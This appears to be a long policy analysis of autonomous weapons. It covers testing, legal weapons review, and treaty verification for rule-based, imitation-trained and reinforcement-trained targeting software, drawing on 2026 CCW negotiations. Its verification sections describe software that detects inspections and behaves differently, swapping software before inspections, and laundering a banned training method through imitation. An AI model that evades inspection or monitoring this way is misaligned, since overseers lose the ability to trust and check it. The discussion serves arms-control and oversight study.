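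Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has said that before AI determines targets, people need confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Staged testing can come reasonably close to that standard for a fixed system that watches open water and gets few updates. No realistic number of trials could do the same for a loitering weapon over a city, because the objects there vary too much and too few of them are valid targets.

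All three designs face the same problems with perception, so the table compares only what each method can establish about the decision policy.

| Method | Written rules | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | That the rules never permit a stated action | For a small network, that it never takes a stated action, but not that the operators decided well | For a small network, that it never takes a stated action, but not that the reward was right |
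| Simulation | Which combinations of conditions lead to unexpected actions | Whether small errors grow once the copy acts for itself | How well it performs, and whether it exploited the training simulator if testers use a different one |
| Field trials | Whether the rules suit real conditions | Whether it copes without information that the operators had | Whether skills from the simulator carry over |
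| Monitoring in service | Which rule led to each shot | When situations stop resembling the recordings | When situations stop resembling the simulator |

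## How does a legal weapons review deal with each design?

Tests can show how a weapon is likely to behave, but a state must decide in a legal review whether it may lawfully use a weapon that behaves that way. The main rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state.

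The duty to review a weapon begins before a working weapon exists. A state that buys a finished weapon must also review it, and cannot simply rely on the seller's review, because the seller may have different treaty obligations. The reviewer judges the weapon's normal, expected use, since people can misuse almost any weapon. She can approve it for some uses and refuse it for others, for example allowing a system on a ship in open water but not at a base beside a town.

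More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but by commonly cited estimates only about 20 or fewer have a regular review procedure. These estimates are several years old, and nobody keeps an official count because states do not have to publish their reviews or say whether they conduct them. According to a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate said that some parties lack procedures while some states outside the Protocol have effective ones.

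### Does the duty bind every state?

The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, as a matter of policy. Whether the other three must review theirs depends on customary law. A practice becomes customary law, which binds states regardless of treaties, if enough states follow it and consider it legally required.

Türkiye rejected that conclusion on 4 September 2026, a few hours before the CCW expert group adopted its report. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said that each state would conduct the reviews mentioned in the report "in accordance with its own obligations", and that accepting the word "must" did not mean acknowledging a settled rule of customary law. The day before, Türkiye had asked the group to delete the phrase "study, development, acquisition or adoption" because it came from a treaty Türkiye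 had not joined. The United States wanted to delete "must". Panama replied that the paragraph's opening words already limited the duty to each state's own obligations, according to the UN transcript of that session.

Ukraine called weapons review an "emerging standard" of international law, which is a weaker claim than saying it is already custom. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since a practice that so few states are known to follow is poor evidence of a customary rule. A better argument against Türkiye's position is that every state has a duty not to use indiscriminate weapons and can hardly fulfil it without finding out what its weapons do. This argument doesn't depend on whether custom requires reviews, but it supports only some kind of check, not necessarily one that starts during development or is done by a lawyer.

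### Why the reviewer has to consider targeting

A lawyer reviewing a rifle asks whether its bullets cause unnecessary suffering and whether a soldier can aim it at a particular target. She does not have to predict whom soldiers will shoot, because they and their commanders will apply the rules of distinction and proportionality later. An autonomous weapon fires without a person considering the individual target, so the reviewer has to assess in advance how the software will respond to the objects it is likely to encounter. The commander still decides where and when to activate the weapon, but he needs her findings to decide properly.

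Some delegations argued that predictability was not a legal requirement. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) answered in a joint statement that, although no IHL treaty lists it separately, the rules on precautions and proportionality both depend on people being able to foresee an attack's effects. Their answer seems right, since the proportionality rule is about expected harm.

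The same statement in the United Nations transcript proposed testing in "representative and anticipated" environments, because otherwise a state could test only in a few settings unlike those where it would use the weapon. The UK wanted states to run simulations only "when necessary", since other evidence may sometimes be enough. Simulations are probably necessary for the base beside the town, because field trials cannot put a crewed rescue helicopter at risk.

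### Reviewing written rules

If a reviewer assesses the base-defence system once for each design, her findings about the interceptors, the recogniser and the town stay the same, because these don't change. Only the way she finds out when the system will fire depends on the design.

She can read the toy policy's four lines and find two legal problems in a few minutes. Line 3 tells the system to engage any approaching drone inside the defended area. That includes a journalist's drone, which no earlier line protects because it sends no friendly reply. Line 2 makes the system look again if the wreckage would fall on houses, but only when there is time to wait. When there is no time, the system moves on to line 3 and fires, however many people are in the houses, so the policy has no proportionality limit in the most urgent cases.

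The legal reviewer can propose changes before anyone builds the system. Many civilian drones broadcast a registration signal, so a new rule could make the system call an operator when it receives one. Attackers might imitate the signal, and officers would have to decide whether to accept that risk. The reviewer could also set a limit on expected harm, above which the system must hold fire. The engineers would then need to show that they can predict where wreckage will fall.

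The reviewer cannot tell from the rules whether "90% certain" is accurate. To find out, testers could collect 1,000 objects that the recogniser identified as drones with about 90% certainty and count how many were drones. If only 700 were, a reviewer who approved the written threshold would in effect be approving a threshold of 70%.

### Reviewing demonstrations

If the makers trained the policy by imitation, the reviewer has no written rule to dispute. With good records of where the data came from, she can read the recordings, the orders in force when the operators made them, and the makers' reasons for leaving some out. The UK told the expert group that "traceable" usually refers to being able to reconstruct things such as a system's data lineage and decision logic, not to tracing a weapon back to a responsible person. The group's final report does not mention traceability or explainability,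 according to Human Rights Watch, so a reviewer who wants these records has to rely on her own state's rules.

Even if a review finds that every recorded shot was lawful, software trained to imitate those shots could still fire unlawfully. The law judges an operator partly by what she could reasonably have known at the time, and the software may lack the information that justified her shot.

She therefore has to learn the policy's behaviour from tests. Testers can repeat one simulated approach and change only the recogniser's certainty score. If the system fires in a tenth of runs at 80% certainty, half at 85% and nearly all at 90%, it behaves as though its threshold were about 85%. She can then ask the officers to justify that figure as they would a written threshold.

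But the figure may differ for other approaches. Five kinds of object, eight directions, three types of weather and ten levels of certainty make 1,200 combinations. Testing each one 100 times would take 120,000 runs, which a simulator can manage. Testers might find, for instance, that the system fires sooner at objects coming from the poorer side of town, but they would miss the effect of any factor that nobody thought to vary.

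She also needs to check whether the software gets the radio warnings that the operators received about returning friendly drones. If it does not, she could approve the system only for nights when no friendly drones are flying, or require an operator to switch it off before they return.

### Reviewing a reward function and simulator

A reward function tells the reviewer what its designers wanted, sometimes with uncomfortable precision. Suppose the designers keep the reward $R$ for a correct engagement and the cost $C$ for a wrongful one, and add a cost $D$ for each death caused by falling wreckage. If $p$ is again the probability that engaging would be right and $h$ is the expected number of deaths on the ground, firing pays when

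$$pR - (1-p)C - hD > 0 .$$

If the object is certainly an attacker ($p = 1$), firing raises the expected reward whenever $h < R/D$. By setting $D = 50R$, the designers have accepted up to a 1 in 50 chance of killing someone on the ground each time the system shoots down a drone.

The reviewer can object to the figure of 1 in 50. She can also object that $R$ is the same whether the drone is heading for a full barracks or an empty car park. A proportionality judgement should treat these cases differently, whatever the size of $R$. The designers could vary $R$ with what the drone threatens and limit $h$ in separate code that the learned policy cannot override.

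Reading the simulator is harder, because its worst faults may be omissions. A lawyer who reads the program is unlikely to notice that wreckage disappears 50 metres above the ground. But she can ask an engineer which civilians the simulator contains, what can happen to them and whether each kind of harm reduces the score. If the engineer says that nothing in the simulation can hit a house, she knows that $D$ never affected the training, even though the reward function contains it.

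Even with a good reward function and a good simulator, the software may not have learned the intended behaviour. The reviewer therefore needs results from a second simulator and from nights when the system only recorded what it would have done. This evidence would help with the other designs too, but it matters more here because she has no rules that determine the shots and no human decisions to compare them with.

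### When does retraining make a new weapon?

Under the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS, states should review any modification that has "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. A rule change that lowers the threshold from 90% to 80% would probably need a review, and its effect on the policy is easy to see.

Retraining is more difficult because engineers cannot tell from the changes to the network how much its behaviour has changed. Comparing average scores can also miss a change in behaviour. If the old and new recognisers each make 100 mistakes when deciding which of 10,000 objects are drones, both are 99% accurate. But if they make those mistakes on different objects, they disagree about 200 of the 10,000. For example, the old version might mistake gulls for drones, while the new one mistakes rescue helicopters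 for drones.

Small changes also add up. If each of 20 updates changes how the system treats 0.5% of objects, together they could change how it treats 10%. Each update may seem insignificant compared with the previous version. States could avoid this problem by comparing each update with the version that lawyers last reviewed.

The expert group disagreed about the test until the end. By September 2026 the draft apparently referred to a "substantial" impact. The UK preferred "material", which it said was more familiar to weapons reviewers. It also pointed out that the draft required a review of whether the modification complied with IHL, when the relevant question is whether the modified weapon can still comply. The United States said it could not accept the clause at all. Brazil then recalled an earlier American proposal to require a review after substantial changes to the circumstances in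 which states can lawfully use the weapon.

That proposal addresses the right legal question. A faster processor may change a great deal inside the weapon without affecting where a state may use it, while a small change in how the weapon recognises helicopters may rule out using it near a hospital. But someone would have to do much of the legal review to find out whether a change required one.

Others wanted a stricter text. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that critics at a meeting with observers that January worried about the word "significantly" because AI systems receive continuous updates. They also wanted reviews to be obligatory. In its March statement *Box IV* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots recommended removing the phrase that set these measures apart from states' "legal obligations". Utrecht University and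 APILS proposed reviewing modified weapons for "continued compliance with international law".

The draft proposal also required modified weapons to comply only with IHL, which applies in armed conflict. If the base shot down a hobbyist's drone in peacetime and the wreckage killed someone, human rights law would govern the case. Article 36 requires the original review to consider every rule of international law that binds the state, so it would be odd for later reviews to leave some out.

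A practical rule would require at least a short review whenever engineers retrain a component that affects firing. They would run the old and new versions on the same legally sensitive cases, such as helicopters, surrendering soldiers and drones above houses. Any new wrongful shot, or a large number of changed decisions in other cases, would trigger a full review. This rule would be stricter than the "significant impact" test but would not require lawyers to start again after every software correction.

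None of these tests deals fully with a weapon that stays the same while its surroundings change. If a company opens a drone delivery route over the town, the system that the reviewer approved last year may start shooting at the delivery drones. The army hasn't modified the system, but the reviewer approved it on the assumption that there would be no such drones. She could prevent this by stating the conditions she assumed and requiring a new review when they no longer apply.

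### Can a state review a weapon that keeps learning?

If a weapon learns after deployment, the software in use soon differs from the software that the lawyer approved. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy on night $t$, and $d_t$ the data that the system collects that night. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1} = U(\pi_t, d_t),$$

where $U$ is the learning procedure. The reviewer can examine $\pi_0$ and $U$, but $d_t$ does not exist yet. The enemy can also influence it by choosing what to fly towards the base. This is the main reason for thinking that learning in service defeats legal review, and Lundgren and Wood reach much the same conclusion about testing.

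The December 2025 text addresses this problem only partly. It says states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. These parameters could be the area, the duration and the types of target. But a system could keep to all of them and still learn to fire at 80% certainty when the reviewer had approved a minimum of 90%.

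Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, makes the most ambitious case for allowing such weapons. She accepts that they are hard to predict and understand, but doubts that IHL requires any minimum level of human control over them. She endorses the legal scholar Alan Schuller's standard, which is that the weapon's compliance with IHL must be reasonably predictable. A reviewer applying this standard would not have to foresee every decision the weapon makes, just as a commander does not foresee every decision his soldiers make. Hua goes further than Schuller, arguing that if designers can program a weapon to minimise civilian harm, military necessity requires them to make its compliance as predictable as they can. She warns that insisting on human approval of every attack could deprive civilians of a tool that might save lives.

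She bases part of her argument on the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning merges training and use, so that the system learns in its operating environment. But her own example, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing against itself, and developers can stop such a program from learning any further before anyone uses it. Her claims about unpredictability therefore apply much better to weapons that keep learning during use than to all weapons trained by reinforcement learning.

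It is hard to show that a weapon will stay reasonably predictable while it learns from a war. The standard is still attractive, because no reviewer can foresee everything even a fixed weapon will do. In service, unlike in a simulator, the software may record only that the object fell. Suppose investigators discover one wrongful shot in ten, and the system counts the other nine as successes. If the penalty for a wrongful shot is nine times the reward for a correct one ($C = 9R$), the nine rewards cancel the one penalty. Firing at any object with even a slight chance of being an attacker then earns a positive reward on average. The weapon could therefore learn to shoot at almost everything, even if its designers wrote an excellent reward function.

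The simplest solution is to freeze each version, so that the weapon collects data but does not learn from it. Developers retrain the software elsewhere, test it and send the result to the reviewer before anyone installs it. The review then still covers the weapon in use, but updates take longer. If attackers change their drones every two weeks and each release takes six weeks, a base will always be using defences trained on older drones. An army in that position will be tempted to shorten the reviews, and it may have good reason to if soldiers are dying.

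Bounded updates allow faster changes within limits that the reviewer has approved. For example, she could let the system adjust its firing threshold between 90% and 99%. If nothing else changes, raising the threshold can only remove shots, so she can check the risk of wrongful shots at 90% and the risk of missed attackers at 99% without reviewing every value in between. This works because only one number changes and its effect is easy to understand. A network with millions of adjustable numbers has no such pair of end points to check. Fixed limits on area and time would still apply, but the reviewer would know little about what the network might learn to do within them.

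Lawyers can review a weapon repeatedly if its updates are rare enough. If 100 systems each learned separately and changed every night, they would produce 3,000 versions in 30 days. A lawyer reviewing one version a day would need more than eight years. Automated tests could reject versions that failed cases the lawyer had chosen in advance, but like a set of written rules for approving software, they would miss the cases that nobody had written down. Combining the data from all 100 systems into one new version each month would make a proper review feasible, but the weapons would no longer learn individually.

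Frozen versions therefore seem to be the only one of these solutions that suits a learned firing policy. Bounded updates could be acceptable for a few simple settings. Hua's standard might someday justify more, but only if the weapon could reliably identify whom and what it had hit.

### Are reviews enough without new law?

Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference that existing international law fully applies to these weapons, and that he saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. He said states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, according to the UN transcript. Türkiye also opposes using the expert group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

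One reasonable argument for relying on reviews is that a reviewer can examine one weapon in one setting, with access to secret software and test results that no foreign government will see. She can require a different reward function or forbid use over a town. A general ban might prevent the base from using a defence that endangers fewer people than the drones it stops. Reviews can also adapt to a new design without years of diplomacy. The UK wants states to share their review practices voluntarily, and says this can build international confidence in the standards they apply.

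Austria's delegate replied that states need legal clarity and should avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". In the example of the base, one state's lawyer might approve a 90% threshold while another insisted on 99%, and both could say they had applied the same rule on precautions. Each state also reviews its own weapons, usually in secret and often when its armed forces want them quickly. Exchanging practices would help only if states revealed enough for others to notice a lenient standard.

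Reviews also cannot add prohibitions to the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty to do that, and recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military objectives "by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a house becomes one only if, for example, soldiers use it. Today a lawyer has to judge whether a weapon can tell fighters from civilians well enough. Under the ICRC's proposal, she would only have to check whether it targets people, which she could usually learn from its target profiles, whatever method produced the policy.

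The restriction to objectives "by nature" might cause a problem at the base, because many small explosive drones are converted civilian models and arguably become military objectives only through their use. A strict reading could stop the system from engaging the weapons it was built to counter. The negotiators would need an exception for objects carrying out an attack, and the reviewer would then have to decide whether the software could recognise such objects.

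An American objection in the expert group unintentionally supports the case for specific rules. The US delegate did not want the report to state without qualification that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used", because some IHL rules depend on technology. His examples were mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons, which all have their own CCW protocols. For those weapons, states decided that general principles applied by each government were not enough. That does not prove that autonomous weapons also need a protocol, but it weakens Russia's general argument for relying on existing law.

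A new treaty that made reviews compulsory would not by itself ensure that states conduct them. Article 36 has required reviews since the Protocol entered into force in 1978, but most parties to the Protocol still have no known procedure for conducting them.

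## Can a treaty treat these designs differently, and could anyone check compliance?

States can keep their weapons reviews secret, so no government knows how carefully another has examined its weapons. A treaty could set the same limits for all states. Its negotiators would have to decide whether those limits depend on the method that produced a weapon's software, on how predictable the weapon's effects are, or on how armed forces use it. That choice would also determine what investigators have to check. They can often find out where a missile landed, but seldom how engineers trained the software used to select its target.

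### Drawing the line by method

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose special oversight for weapons that meet two criteria. First, the weapon needs machine learning or other AI methods to function, and those methods bring risks such as failure in unfamiliar environments. Second, at least one capability that needs these methods contributes to or advises on decisions about lethal force, whether or not a human oversees the weapon.

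These criteria leave out older weapons such as Harpy, whose simple tracking functions the researchers consider predictable. They would cover the base's defence system once it used a learned recogniser, even if it followed the four-line toy policy. They would cover five of the six ways to combine a perception component with a policy, leaving out only the one in which people write both. A treaty built on these criteria would therefore treat imitation, reinforcement learning and written rules with a learned recogniser alike. It would also cover decision support software.

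Wide coverage makes sense because a false identification can lead to deaths whatever policy the weapon then follows. The exemption is harder to defend, since the Patriot software that misidentified the Tornado applied criteria that people had written. A manufacturer could also escape oversight by replacing a good learned recogniser with a worse hand-written one, or by arguing that the weapon does not need its network because it can still fire without it.

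A definition usually attributed to China is far narrower. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it as covering only systems that expand their capabilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention. They object that this excludes most weapons in use or close to it. A policy trained by reward may surprise its designers in the simulator, but it stops gaining abilities when they freeze it. Only a weapon that keeps learning in service could qualify, and its owner could avoid the label by claiming to have expected the changes. A state could therefore support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything in its arsenal.

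### Drawing the line by predictable effects

The ICRC has warned that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with IHL because their effects are difficult to predict and limit, Anews reports. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons as well as those that target people. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS similarly prohibits the use of a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances.

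Whether a weapon meets this rule depends as much on where it is used as on its design. Patriot's written rules were not predictable enough in a sky full of friendly aircraft, but a policy trained by reward might be predictable enough over open water. A landmine's policy is very simple, yet whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it. The rule would be hardest to meet for weapons that learn after deployment, because nobody can examine beforehand the data that will change them.

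"Predictable" can also refer to either individual errors or the error rate. Suppose weapon A attacks the wrong object in 1% of engagements everywhere, though nobody can predict which ones. If the errors are independent, a commander can expect about ten in 1,000 engagements, and the number will fall between 4 and 16 about 95% of the time. Weapon B attacks the wrong object in only 0.1% of engagements in the region where its makers tested it, but in a new region its error rate could be anything up to 30%, so the commander might get one error or 300 in 1,000 engagements.

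A rule requiring predictable effects should stop her from taking B to the new region. It might allow A anywhere, even though A does ten times as much harm as B in the region where both are well understood. Predictability cannot be the only requirement, because a weapon that always hits schools is predictable. The December text also prohibits attacks on civilians and inherently indiscriminate weapons. It sets no standard for how accurate a forecast must be, so each state would judge that for its own weapons.

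### Drawing the line by use

Limits on use apply regardless of the technology. The December text asks states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, to keep these weapons within a defined perimeter, and to use them only against military objects. A delegate from Nigeria praised the group's definition for being "technologically neutral", according to a United Nations transcript. With this approach, negotiators do not have to agree on what counts as AI, or revise the treaty when engineers invent a new training method.

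However, limits on use do not separate good software from bad. Two drones could both be limited to attacking military vehicles within one square kilometre for ten minutes, even if one mistakes 1% of buses for army trucks and the other mistakes 30%. A small area and a short time reduce the number of buses each drone will meet, but not the chance that it will mistake a bus for an army truck.

The table shows which weapons each kind of line would cover.

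| Weapon | Machine learning contributes to the use of force | Capabilities expand beyond expectations | Effects are unpredictable | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules, hand-written recogniser | No | No | Where conditions differ from those the writers had in mind | Yes |
| Written rules, learned recogniser | Yes | No | Where objects differ from the training data | Yes |
| Frozen policy from imitation | Yes | No | Where operators relied on information the software lacks | Yes |
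| Frozen policy from reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Where the simulator was wrong | Yes |
| Policy that learns after deployment | Yes | Possibly | Almost everywhere | Yes |
| Decision support with a learned recogniser | Yes | No | Outside the rule, because a person decides | No |

A treaty can combine these approaches. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September 2026, Switzerland's delegate described the logic of the group's text as "two-tier", prohibiting some systems and regulating others. In practice, the text combines rules about effects with rules about use.

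### The clause on real-time machine learning

The December text named a training method only once. It said states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

This clause does not apply to how engineers trained a frozen policy. The word "including" also makes continued learning only one example of the problem. A written rule that widened the search area by five kilometres whenever the weapon found nothing would also change a mission parameter. The weapon's makers could reply that an officer approved the wider area when she approved the rule. The clause does not say whether approval in advance counts as human intervention.

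The text then went through three more versions before the final report, according to the UN disarmament office's list of documents (UNODA (2026)). On 3 September the chair told delegations that his changes to paragraph 37D, which appears to be this clause, were mainly stylistic. He had also replaced terms such as "substantially", which he thought unhelpfully ambiguous, with "material" throughout the text.

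The next day Türkiye's delegate gave its reading of paragraph 36D, which seems to be the same clause renumbered. The UN transcript records the delegate saying that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, including for self-protection and navigation. On that reading, a weapon could change how it defends itself without breaking the rule, as long as someone had authorised self-defence.

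The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date is 4 September because the delegates had agreed to stop the clock. A limit on mission parameters was in the text a few hours earlier, so it very probably survived. It is less certain that the words "real-time machine learning" did. Neither Türkiye's statement nor the list of deletions that Human Rights Watch published mentions them. If they were removed, the clause would still cover a weapon whose learning took it outside its assigned area, but nothing in the report would refer specifically to a training method.

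### What delegations took out

Human Rights Watch says some states, including Russia and the United States, weakened widely supported provisions. It says the final report no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that it covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions covered all of international law.

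The removal of the reference to design and development matters most for the differences between the three methods. The December text said that its prohibitions and measures "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of these weapons. A commander can comply with a rule on use by keeping a weapon away from a town, but developers decided years earlier which operators the software copied or how heavily its reward function penalized a damaged roof.

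Explainability was dropped from the draft in stages. On 3 September, Peru still welcomed the draft's requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile complained that explainability no longer had equal standing with them, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. The adopted text contained none of the four terms. The chair had acknowledged, apparently about these words, that some delegations did not see them as agreed terms in IHL or share an interpretation of them. Those delegations had a point, because an engineer could call a network explainable because of a heat map that explains very little. But a requirement to explain each shot would have been easy to meet with written rules and hard with a large network, so it was the closest the text came to favouring one design.

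The chair had already removed a paragraph on weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The December version of that paragraph said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring such weapons, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. The chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile and New Zealand were among those that regretted the deletion. The deletion also affects verification. Inspectors could look for prohibited weapons in a depot in peacetime, but an army breaks a rule on use only when it uses the weapon, and inspectors are least likely to get access during a war.

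### Two more years

The Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group a two-year mandate that lets it recommend whether the new instrument should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under international humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

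Most parties wanted more. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' own count had reached 98, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block a mandate. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

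Supporters mainly argue that negotiations should start soon. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, so that rules would exist before these weapons become entrenched in military practice (Human Rights Watch (2026)). The UN human rights office warned that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of them. According to the UN transcript, Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve any of the outstanding issues.

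Opponents reply, as Russia did in September, that existing law is enough. The United States presented its concerns about the September draft as technical. Its delegate said states belong to different treaties, so the text had to separate what the law already requires from what it does not. Türkiye accepted the report only as a "technical reference" and wants any document to remain a framework that records where states agree.

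The hardest question for supporters is what a treaty would achieve if the main producers stayed out. States that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. The producers do take part in the CCW, where they can keep the text weak. The two-year mandate keeps them in the talks but leaves open whether the result will be binding.

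### Why a missile is easier to check than software

Treaty verification has worked for weapons that look alike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet-designed missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that were identical on the outside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. The two missiles carried different warhead configurations, so experts developed equipment that told them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted.

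That check relied on a physical quantity that experts from both sides could measure and interpret in the same way. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, argue that there is no comparable method for detecting harmful AI behaviour before it occurs. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

If one copy of the base's defence system ran the four-line policy and another ran a network trained by reward, the two would weigh the same and give off the same heat. They might also behave the same on a quiet night.

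Inspectors who got access to the software would still learn only what was installed that day. Replacing a warhead takes equipment and time, and other states may notice. Replacing software means copying a file. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and 1% of them run prohibited software. If inspectors examine 300 drones chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\% .$$

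If the army learns an hour in advance which 300 drones the inspectors have chosen, it can install permitted software on all of them, and the chance of finding the prohibited version falls to zero. The army can reinstall the prohibited version that evening.

### Counting hardware

States can count launchers, drones and interceptors without seeing any code. A treaty could cap their number, which would limit the damage bad software could do. But states couldn't tell from a count which of the three designs a weapon uses. Counting computer modules would be a poor check, because armies can use the same modules just for navigation.

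Hardware can sometimes show whether an operator could have controlled a drone. If a drone has neither a radio receiver nor a fibre-optic cable connecting it to an operator, no operator can have chosen its target during the final approach. A treaty could require a working link of either kind, and experts could look for one in wreckage. But a drone with a link may still choose its own targets, so finding one would not prove that an operator chose the target.

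### Inspecting code and data

Inspectors could read the conditions in a policy made of written rules and prove, for instance, that it never permits an engagement outside a set area. A learned policy would be a file of perhaps millions of numbers. Inspectors could test it, but they could not reliably tell from the numbers how engineers had trained it.

A treaty that banned reinforcement learning but allowed imitation learning would be easy to evade unless it covered every earlier step in the software's history. A manufacturer could train a policy by reinforcement learning, record its choices in a simulator, and then train a second network to imitate them. The second network would be a product of imitation learning but would behave much like the first. Skydio used imitation in a similar way when it trained a network to copy its motion planner, a conventional program.

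Inspectors would therefore need the training data, the reward function, the simulator and the training logs. They could repeat part of the training to see whether it gave the same result. This would require far more access than reading the finished software, and a state could still keep a different version elsewhere.

Türkiye stated that nobody has to share source code or training data, so the September report cannot be treated as a basis for such access. The earlier December text encouraged states to exchange practices on legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with regard for national security and commercial secrets. It did not provide for inspections by other states.

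Refusing to share a weapon's code and data protects more than commercial secrets, because an enemy could use the code to find the weapon's weaknesses. But without the code and data, outsiders cannot check whether the weapon complies with a treaty that bans a particular kind of learning. If a state wants such a ban but keeps its own code and data secret, other states have to trust its claim that it complies.

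Supervised tests would reveal less. The owner would keep the software on its own computers, while inspectors would bring scenarios the owner had not seen and receive only the software's decisions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a weaker arrangement, in which states would agree on testing standards in a voluntary consortium and each government would test its own weapons with its own personnel. They point out that this can work without disclosing sensitive details. The plan would help a state that wants to test its weapons well, but it would not reassure anyone who suspects that state of cheating.

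Supervised tests can fail too, because weapon software could be written to recognise an inspection and behave differently during it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the version they tested is the one in the weapons. They could compare digital fingerprints, short codes computed from each file that change if the file is altered. Matching fingerprints show that two files are the same, but inspectors need a trustworthy way to read the file in the weapon. Otherwise, a program written to deceive them could report the permitted fingerprint.

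### Records that reveal tampering

A treaty could instead require each weapon to keep a record of every engagement, with the time, the place, the target profile and the person who activated it. To make later changes detectable, software can link the records. If $r_t$ is record number $t$ and $H$ is the function that computes a fingerprint, then

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, r_t).$$

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing record 40 changes fingerprint 40 and all the later ones. The army would send its latest fingerprint to a neutral body every day. This would not reveal the records, because nobody can reconstruct a detailed record from its fingerprint. If a strike later killed civilians, the army could show investigators the relevant records, and they could check that nobody had altered them since the army sent the fingerprint covering them.

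Such records are well suited to checking limits on use. They could show that a weapon fired six times when its limit was four, or was active for two hours instead of ten minutes. They are almost useless for checking limits on design method, because a shot chosen by a cloned policy and a shot chosen by a written rule leave the same entry.

They also cannot show that the original entries were true. A jammed drone would record the wrong position, and an army could feed its weapons false data or switch the recorder off. Counting hardware would help a little. If an army declared 500 interceptors in spring and has 420 in autumn, it should have a firing record or another explanation for each of the 80 missing interceptors. A loitering weapon would have to send its records by radio before it strikes, and the enemy may be jamming the radio.

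The December text contained a modest version of this idea, a requirement that states have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have violated IHL. Linked records would make those investigations more credible to outsiders, if states chose to share them.

### Watching what weapons do

Observers can gather satellite images, wreckage and video without permission from the weapons' owner. This evidence can often show where a strike took place, what it hit and how many weapons took part, and sometimes that software must have chosen the targets. If 40 drones all switch to new targets within a tenth of a second, for example, the change was too fast for human operators to have made it. Even then, observers could not tell whether the drones followed written rules or a learned policy.

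A rule is therefore easier to check when it depends less on what happened inside the weapon. If a treaty bans autonomous attacks in cities, it is easy to confirm that a strike hit a city, but the weapon's owner can claim that an operator chose the target. A ban on all strikes there would remove that excuse, but it would no longer be a rule about autonomy. Checking a rule about foreseeable effects requires evidence of what the owner knew, which is mostly in the owner's test reports. In a war, much of the other evidence comes from the side that was attacked, and the attacker will dispute it.

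### Arms control without strong verification

Some agreements have restrained states without formal inspections. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from a US think tank, compares attempts to limit weapons from ancient times onwards. It relates their success to how desirable and how feasible each limit was. Desirability depends on how horrible people find the weapon, weighed against its military value, which CNAS considers the most important factor. Feasibility depends on how clear the limit is, whether states can keep to it in practice and verify compliance, and how many states must cooperate.

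The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has worked remarkably well so far, according to CNAS. It is narrow and well understood, and armies lose little by complying because they can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Gas is a stronger example of restraint because it has real military value. Even the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it hard to breathe, see and aim. Most states have still refrained from using it, partly because they fear their enemies would use it in return.

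States at first observed limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities, but abandoned them after finding them impractical in war. A rule that a person must approve every shot could fail in the same way. If 50 drones reach a base within a minute, its crew has 1.2 seconds for each, and a commander who expects such an attack will want to switch to automatic fire.

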